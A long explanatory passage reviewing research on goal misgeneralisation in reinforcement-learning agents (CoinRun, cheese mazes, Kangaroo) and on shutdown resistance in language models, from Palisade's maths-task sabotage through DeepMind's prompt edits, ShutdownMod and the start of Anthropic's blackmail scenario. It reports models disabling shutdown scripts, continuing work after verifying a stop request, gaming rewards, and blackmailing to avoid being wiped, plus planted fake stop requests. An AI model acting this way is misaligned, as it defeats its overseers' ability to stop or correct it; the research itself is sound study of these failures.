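Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but the scores alone don't establish that in every game. A network may lose track of its own figure after a change of colour simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Agents that worked from a list of objects, as SCoBots do, were largely unaffected by changes of colour, but they also often failed when the rules of the game changed. Five of the six deep learning algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, and each agent had trained on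 only one version of one game, so the results may not carry over to systems with broader training.

Kangaroo shows another way to misread a drop in score. The player, a mother kangaroo, has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts clears the way, yet all six agents' scores fell from the thousands to below 100. Delfosse and colleagues had already noted that punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, and agents tend to learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Such an agent has learned what the game rewards, but without monkeys it has nothing to punch, so its low score could be mistaken for a sign that it relied on the monkeys as a cue. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level.

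## Agents that seemed to seek a coin or a piece of cheese

An agent's score can fall in an unfamiliar setting because it can no longer act competently, or because it still acts skilfully but towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies the second kind of failure. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little R in a new setting because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward, R′. The two rewards must have been correlated during training, or the agent would not have scored well there. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents.

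### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen, so the software generates the levels at random. The obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so agents had no reason to learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

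Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so they also worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed less often than that, which suggests that the coin still had some effect on its path.

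They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped more. The original failure therefore wasn't due to an inability to recognise or reach coins. Nothing in the original training had required the agent to use the coin rather than its position.

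Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found a different remedy, which was to spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never encountered one. A few mismatched levels therefore largely prevented the problem in CoinRun, besides helping an analyst notice it, as a few mismatched mazes would have done in the maze with the misleading floor.

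### The value estimate and the end wall

The CoinRun agent is a neural network with two outputs: an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate guides the actor's training but does not directly determine the agent's moves, so the critic might have learned to associate coins with reward even though the actor ignored them.

Langosco and colleagues tested this with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made saliency maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps alone could not rule out a small effect of the coin. The image comparison was clearer evidence because it varied the coin separately from the stage of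 the level.

"Move right" and "go to the end wall" also predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To test which the agent was doing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, although the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to positions next to the wall.

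This is a simple version of Lindsey's worry that different parts of one model may be inconsistent with each other. A researcher who treated the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

### What the feature attributions could show

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already looked inside a CoinRun agent. They reduced the activations of one hidden layer to a small number of features and calculated how much each feature, at each point on the screen, contributed to the critic's estimate of success. Several features corresponded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

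They tested some of these interpretations by editing the network's weights. When they made the agent blind to the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised the unedited agent's figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The edit still showed that the agent used this feature to avoid buzzsaws.

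Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin. If an agent blind to coins had still finished its levels, that would have been good evidence that it didn't need to see the coin, even without a test that moved the coin. The attributions alone could not show this, because the coin was a reliable sign in every level that the end was near. One would therefore expect the coin feature to contribute positively whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall, which may suggest that the coin feature depended partly on the coin's surroundings, but a single case is weak evidence.

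The network they published does run past a moved coin unless it happens to bump into the coin. Langosco's test levels come from a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position changes for that network.

Hilton and colleagues proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that hints at the problem, though they regard it as highly unproven. It holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, it seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but not the position of the coin relative to the end. However, the hypothesis is about whether researchers can interpret features, and an interpretable coin feature doesn't show that the agent is seeking coins.

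### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in agents that move through a maze to a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square block at the top right. Agents trained with larger blocks found the cheese more often in other parts of the maze, but position still influenced them unless the block was quite large.

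Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the agent trained with a five-by-five block of squares. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to any square. The agent has to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner at the square where the paths to them separate, which the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training block.

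The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Someone who always predicted "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was:

- further from the top-right corner in a straight line;
- more steps away from the decision square;
- further from the decision square in a straight line.

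An agent that only compared the lengths of its routes would have no use for the straight-line distance to the cheese, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it. The evidence is fairly weak, since the distances from the decision square to the cheese in steps and in a straight line have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving either out of the model lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point. They are confident that the number of steps matters but more cautious about the straight-line distance. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner where it used to be lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, so the old location clearly helps to predict what the agent does.

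### Editing the cheese's location inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent largely through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information, since otherwise the 11% would be close to zero.

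The result was weaker when the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Activations from mazes with the cheese at a random location changed the probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place. This difference is in the expected direction, but Mini and colleagues admit that it is smaller than it should be if the channels encoded only the cheese's location. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

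They also redirected the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. They set one number in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to a target square and took the root that corresponds to the number of moves. For a path of t moves:

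P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

P is a typical probability of making the correct move at each step, so a path does not score low merely because it is long. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

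Mini and colleagues also tried steering the agent. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing the maze with a version in which the path reached further up into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

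The agent's usual pursuit of cheese therefore depends on what the cheese vector represents, but the experiment does not show that its usual trips to the corner depend on what the top-right vector represents.

The cheese vector may also not represent a goal. Subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. The edits may change where the network detects cheese without changing its tendency to approach it.

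### Why neither description is complete

The agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes walks to the corner instead, and in some mazes it goes to neither. Wanting the cheese doesn't explain the trips to the corner, since the agent sees the whole maze at every step. Wanting the corner doesn't explain why it reaches the cheese so often. It also doesn't fully explain the agent's success in training, when the cheese could be anywhere in a block of 25 squares and an agent that just went to the corner would often have missed it.

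More accurately, the agent tends to head for the top right and to turn off towards cheese that is close to its route or the corner. This description is less tidy than a single goal, and the model with three distances is still wrong in more than one maze in six. But the description gives an observer some idea of what the agent will do in a new maze, which neither of the simpler descriptions does reliably.

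### Goals or habits

One objection is that these agents have no goals and have only learned habits, such as pressing right and jumping over obstacles. *CoinRun* (2023) gives this some support. Its trained agent did only 3.63% better than a program that randomly alternates between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right. The paper considers it plausible that even this advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. However, CoinRun rewards only collecting the coin, so the comparison presumably measures coins collected. An agent that was very good at reaching the end of the level could also do badly on that measure.

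*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes between a shortcut in the policy, such as "press right", and a shortcut in the reward function, such as "being at the right-hand end is good". The term goal misgeneralisation emphasises shortcuts in the reward function. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from a fixed rule. For an observed path τ, they compare two probabilities:

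p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The upper sum runs over possible reward functions R, and the lower sum runs over "devices" d, which are fixed rules that turn an observation into a move. In both sums, η is the weight given to each possibility before the path is seen. Goal misgeneralisation requires that reward is low in the new setting and that p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

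They tried the test in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led directly to the goal's old location, the negative logarithms of the probabilities were 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so the agent explanation was about 8 million times more probable. For an agent that moved at random until it came across a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so the test favoured the device explanation.

But the researchers had scripted these paths themselves, so the experiment shows that the test can separate clear cases, but not that the trained CoinRun agent would pass it. The result also depends on which devices the test allows. Here a device could detect only the type of square in front of it, which makes a direct path across the grid hard to reproduce. A device that could detect the whole screen might explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour about as well as a goal does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge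 that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

The sceptic has a good case about CoinRun. The agent passed through the permeable wall, which fits "move right" better than it fits any destination, and moving in one direction is close to a habit. The agent needs considerable skill to get past obstacles in new layouts, but that is compatible with either a habit or an objective.

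The evidence that the agent has a goal is stronger in the maze. Reaching a particular square often means moving away from it first, and the agent can find such routes in mazes it has never seen. Changing one number inside the network can also make the agent go somewhere else. The location where the network registers cheese therefore helps to explain many different routes. This is enough to call reaching the cheese an objective in the modest sense used for language models, although its influence depends on the agent's situation.

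Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game is harder to classify. The agent gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. This suggests a goal of collecting keys, but the agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. In those episodes it was responding to how keys look rather than to their use.

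### Training on levels that separate the cues

Placing the coin at random in a few training levels works if the designers know that position is the problem, but they may vary position and overlook something else. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Because the target in training was always a yellow line, the agent could not have learned whether colour or shape mattered.

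*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* lets the training process search for informative levels. A level's regret is the highest expected reward any policy could obtain there minus the current agent's expected reward. Training concentrates on levels with high regret. Suppose an agent always runs to the right-hand end and a coin is worth 10. Its regret is close to zero in ordinary levels, but as high as 10 in a level where it runs past a coin it could have collected. Training will therefore focus on such levels even if they are rare.

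The paper reports that this approach helps mitigate goal misgeneralisation. It also finds that choosing the levels where the agent gets the least reward can fail when some levels offer little reward to any agent. A level with an unreachable coin, for example, would always look like one of the worst and would teach the agent nothing. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better on such a level. But the search can choose only from levels that the designers' software can generate. If the software always puts the coin at the end, running to the end won't cause high regret in any level.

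*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and plan how to reach them. A separate component, the estimator, evaluates each target and can reject it. Addressing goal misgeneralisation was not the paper's aim, but it argues that a better estimator would reduce the problem because the agent would be less likely to favour bad targets. This should help with targets that the agent cannot reach. It is less clear that it would help in CoinRun, because the right-hand end of a level is a target the agent can reach.

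## Shutdown resistance and the survival drive it was taken to show

The agents in mazes and video games learned their goals from rewards, and researchers had to infer those goals from the agents' movements. A language model receives its task in writing, which should make its goal easier to identify. But when the task conflicts with another instruction, an observer may mistake the model's way of resolving the conflict for a motive of its own. The best-studied case began in 2025, when the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some models disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down.

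### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems on an isolated computer, and the model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the computer down, which would stop the model from finishing. Some models disabled or altered the shutdown program and completed the set. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs. ScienceAlert reports that xAI's Grok 4 checked that its sabotage had worked before it went back to the maths.

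Palisade also tried telling the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the program in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run.

Some journalists presented the results as evidence of a will to survive. Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, wrote of AI's "seeming instinct for self-preservation". Palisade favours another explanation. Its spokesman, Petr Lebedev, compared the models to a robot sent for coffee, which looks both ways before crossing because it couldn't fetch the coffee if a car hit it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade thinks reinforcement learning most likely taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, but wants more research to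 check this.

When Palisade asked the models to explain themselves, many admitted the sabotage and said that they had needed to finish the task. Such explanations are only hypotheses about the cause, but Palisade could test one of them. A model usually receives a system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing rules, and a user prompt, which contains the user's request. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's rules first. When the shutdown instruction was in the user prompt, models often reported that they had ignored it because the developer's instructions ranked higher. If that had been the real reason, moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made them obey it. Instead, they disabled the shutdown program more often.

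### How Google DeepMind removed the conflict

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated whether the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. They reconstructed Palisade's environment from its published transcripts and ran several versions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would also discard the work it had already done. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the notice.

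| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the notice comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

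In the first version, most of the other 93% of runs did not involve sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the files involved. With the advance warning, it still sometimes explored the computer or tried to disable the shutdown program. The researchers found that in the runs where it did not comply, Gemini repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it had to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress.

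This suggested the third version, which told Gemini not to worry about the unfinished maths. The same edit also told it to keep requesting problems, because the researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice when it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from clarifying which action counted as compliance rather than from reducing resistance, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

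The fourth version was meant to provoke any instinct for self-preservation. The fifth went back to the original instructions and changed only the timing of the notice, so that Gemini could now obey it without losing anything in the maths task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and a perfect score over 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow that resistance might appear in a larger sample or a modified environment. They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, and that the environment has too many confounders to provide good evidence of such a drive, though they do not claim to have ruled one out.

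They also regard the results as a warning about accidents, since a developer can't foresee every conflict an agent will meet. A model that takes the shutdown notice for an obstacle it is supposed to overcome is making a mistake, but if it knows the user wants it to stop, carrying on is misalignment, even if its only goal is to finish some arithmetic.

### Whether Gemini took the notice for a puzzle

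Gemini's chain of thought often mentioned the possibility that the notice was a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. The researchers had another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the reasoning, and people checked a sample of its classifications. The possibility that the notice was part of the challenge came up in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89% of those with one.

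Suspicious non-compliant runs fell from about 31% of all runs without the warning to about 14% with it, so the increase in their share of non-compliant runs doesn't mean that the warning made Gemini more suspicious overall. Total non-compliance fell more sharply, from 93% to 16%. The warning may have removed most of the other reasons for not complying, so that most of the remaining non-compliant runs were suspicious ones.

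The percentages also cannot show that suspicion caused non-compliance, because the researchers did not report how often Gemini had the same thought in runs where it complied. If it was suspicious in 89% of those too, the thought would make no difference. The researchers could have tested this more directly by changing the prompt only to assure the model that the notice was genuine.

One reader of the study objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. If you are taking a maths quiz and are told that someone may come to take your pen and that you should let them, hiding the pen is an odd response. A member of the DeepMind team thought an escape room was a better comparison. The problems were trivially easy and the notice was dramatic, so a player might reasonably assume that the aim was to get round it. This analogy fits the version without a warning quite well, but it fits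 less well when the instructions say that the model must comply, even though suspicion was most common among the failures in that version.

### Which model reached 97%

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later and much larger experiments, which covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about shutdown, and six did when instructed to allow it.

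The 97% figure is for Grok 4 with the instruction in the system prompt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives further figures for the user prompt. Together with those in ScienceAlert, they show how much Grok 4's behaviour depended on the wording and position of one instruction.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Position | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown | System prompt | 97% |
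| Allow shutdown | User prompt | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | User prompt | 67% |
| Allow shutdown as a priority over any other instruction | User prompt | 2% |

Press reports obscured whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user prompt. Live Science and Landymore both quote the strictest wording and then say that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, so readers would assume that this wording caused the increase. The 97% figure comes from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, and the strictest wording nearly eliminated resistance when it was in the user prompt. Landymore's 23% for o3 probably also comes from the system prompt, because Thorstad gives 2% for o3, and 0% for GPT-5, with an ordinary instruction in the user prompt.

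Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. This is some evidence against the theory that ambiguity was the whole problem, because the same sentence should be at least as clear when it comes from a higher authority. The models may have treated the user's request to solve the problems as the current task and the system prompt as background, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

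These rates can't be compared with Google DeepMind's because Palisade counted successful sabotage, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance, including a harmless look at a file. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of Palisade's early runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown, but in only 84% of DeepMind's runs with a similar warning, though the two environments also differed slightly.

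But the difference in counting doesn't explain everything. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment with their own strict measure, and those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. So two prompts that both seem clear to a human reader can have quite different effects.

Thorstad gives four reasons for treating Palisade's results as weak evidence about whether people could shut down a catastrophically dangerous AI. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested. The first two reasons are sound. The third is weaker because it relies on tests that put the instruction in the user prompt, where o3 and GPT-5 almost always complied. Resistance was more common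 when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is where a company would normally put a standing safety rule. The fourth does not cover Grok 4, which DeepMind's Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test.

### The dispute over instrumental reasons

Palisade's researchers replied to the DeepMind study that they had never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive. They saw its results as compatible with their view that models resisted shutdown to complete a task. Researchers who agree on this can still disagree about how worrying the behaviour is, which was the main question in a long exchange under the DeepMind study.

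The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued years earlier that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Staying switched on is one of them, since an agent that has been turned off can rarely finish anything. This is called instrumental convergence, and it does not require an agent to value its own existence. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler gave this reason for expecting a "survival drive" by default, as quoted in ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*. The phrase can therefore refer to the same tendency that others offer as the alternative to a survival drive.

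A critic of the DeepMind study argued that it had explained away the interesting part, the models' recognition that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task. The critic thought this reasoning could lead a more capable system to seek power, and that clear instructions had overridden it without showing that it was absent. The critic expected longer and more demanding training to strengthen the reasoning, and doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

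A member of the DeepMind team answered by separating two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing a task it has been given. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself in any situation. The narrow kind accounted for all the observations, so the case study was no longer evidence for the general kind, although it did not rule it out.

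The critic thought a model could be dangerous without a general survival drive. In every conversation, it could work out afresh that staying on was useful for whatever goal it had been given, and the result would be much the same as a permanent drive. The DeepMind researcher replied that this was the crux, because developers who control the goal in each conversation can add a constraint that always comes first, such as never doing anything that a fully informed creator would disapprove of. On this view, a model that takes its goals from the prompt is a powerful and dangerous tool, but easier to manage than one with goals of its own.

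Another participant proposed a test that would replace the specific instruction about shutdown with a general one, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", and predicted that models would still resist. The DeepMind researcher also expected resistance, but thought it would happen because a model in such a strange situation wouldn't know what the user intended. Since both expected the same result, the test would do little to resolve their disagreement unless the prompt also made the user's intent clear without mentioning shutdown.

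A developer would write an overriding constraint in the system prompt, but Palisade found that instructions were less effective there than in the user prompt, at least for these models. In the user prompt, the strongest wording reduced even Grok 4's resistance to 2%, so the models could put an instruction ahead of the task. The evidence supports the critic's claim that task-protecting behaviour was present, and the DeepMind researcher's claim that instructions could usually control it. It gives little indication of whether they would still control it in a much more capable system.

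### What the prompt edits cannot separate

Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the instrumental argument more exact. Suppose that someone will press an agent's shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and that the agent can reduce this to a lower probability f. Let U be how much the agent values what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, and P how much it values what it expects if somebody does. Thornley's proof works with preferences rather than numbers, but in numbers the agent's gain from interfering is:

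[f · P + (1 − f) · U] − [g · P + (1 − g) · U] = (g − f)(U − P)

The gain is positive whenever U is greater than P, so an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will interfere. If P is greater, the agent will try to get the button pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button to get there.

An instruction to allow shutdown may give a model a reason to care about tampering itself. Let c be the weight the model gives to that reason. In Palisade's test, interfering turns a certain shutdown into none, so g − f is 1. U − P has two possible parts: T, the value of finishing the task, and S, any value the model places on continuing to run for its own sake. The model then resists when:

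T + S > c

A language model doesn't literally compute this sum, but the sum shows what the experiments can and can't distinguish. DeepMind's clarified prompt may have removed an ambiguity, lowering T by making it clear that the maths no longer mattered. Or it may have raised c, so that a stronger instruction overruled a preference that was still there. Either change ends the resistance, whether S is zero or just smaller than c.

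We can learn more about S from the control in which the shutdown came after the task. The maths was finished, so T was close to zero, and the prompt did not include the stronger instruction. All three models still complied, so any value they placed on continuing to run was too weak to outweigh an ordinary request to shut down. That value could still have changed the outcome of the original test, where it would have been added to the value of finishing the task.

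Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced was a less sensitive test than it seems. The researchers added this threat to a prompt that already produced 100% compliance, so a moderate increase in S would have had no visible effect. Adding it to the prompt with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because a small effect in either direction could have changed the rate.

In a test with less effective instructions, Palisade told the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance increased substantially in every model, which is the best evidence in these experiments for some sensitivity to survival. But the warning also resembles a line from a film, and Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. The increase alone is not enough to tell whether a model resisted because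 it preferred to survive or because it was playing the part of a threatened machine.

Palisade also changed the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", which should weaken resistance if the models were protecting themselves. Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models.

An independent tester reran Palisade's code with a prompt that described shutdown as part of the task, rewarded in the same way as correct answers. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and OpenAI's codex-mini avoided it once. When the tester added a warning that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice and the other two never did. The tester had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the fairest of the three. That result fits the theory that these models pursue whatever seems likely to count as success.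 But it has the same limitation as DeepMind's fourth version, because the prompt was already strong enough to hide a weak preference for avoiding shutdown.

### Requests that a model can check

It can also be unclear who sent a request to stop. Text that appears during a task may come from the operator or from an attacker who planted it in a file, and a well-designed agent should obey the operator and ignore the attacker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a tool for checking whether a shutdown request carried the signature of a trusted operator. The researchers inserted requests into recorded programming work from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000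 tests.

Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check or a named trusted operator, and non-compliance was usually much higher.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Not compliant, with the check | Not compliant, without it |
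|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Most of the models may therefore have been ignoring text of doubtful origin rather than protecting themselves or their work. The comparison is imperfect because the protocol also includes instructions about shutdown and a reminder with each request, and these may have made the models take the requests more seriously.

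The researchers also planted fake stop requests in data that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Gemini's rate of shutdown resistance was 4%, compared with Fable 5's 23%, but an attacker could have stopped Gemini more easily. A low rate can therefore reflect gullibility as well as good behaviour.

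Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because some models confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still kept working. This happened in 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In another run, it treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry.

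A separate model sorted the agents' stated reasons for not complying. In the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of cases and put the task first in 22.0%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half. In 18.5% of the responses counted as non-compliant on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop without asking for a delay, but chose the action for postponing a shutdown. As with Gemini in the maths test, some apparent resistance came from a model that accepted the shutdown and picked the wrong action. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons do not establish the underlying motive.

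The timing of the requests offers some evidence that does not depend on those statements. If models resist to protect their work, they should resist more often when they have more of it to lose. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the beginning of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it became less likely to call the request suspicious. The two patterns suggest that resistance has different causes in different settings, which a single rate of "shutdown resistance" would combine.

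These experiments are closer to ordinary use than Palisade's, but they measure only how models respond to a shutdown request that has already arrived. The models had no opportunity to prevent the request or tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Their goals also came from the recorded tasks, so the results provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training.

To test for self-preservation in particular, an experimenter would have to remove the unfinished task and leave only the model's own continuation at stake. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that attempts this by having a model judge whether to replace one AI system with another, first as the system in use and then as its possible replacement. If the model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would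 be the replacement, the benchmark counts this as self-preservation bias.

The swap changes only which system the model is supposed to be and keeps the facts the same, so an unfinished task can't explain the difference, but role-playing still can. A model might argue for whichever side it has been assigned without preferring to continue running. The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's experiments on blackmail under threat of replacement.

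## Blackmail and the self-preservation models write about

In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic described experiments in which language models blackmailed an executive who was about to have them wiped. Many models first wrote about the threat to their existence, which could mean that they wanted to survive, though here too they may only have been playing a part. Because the motive is written down, an investigator can remove those words, run the model again and see whether the blackmail stops.

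### The scenario

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues print the version of the scenario that they adapted for their tests. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at SummitBridge, a consulting firm. The session begins at 4:53 p.m., and the inbox reveals that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install another system. It also reveals that Kyle is having an affair.

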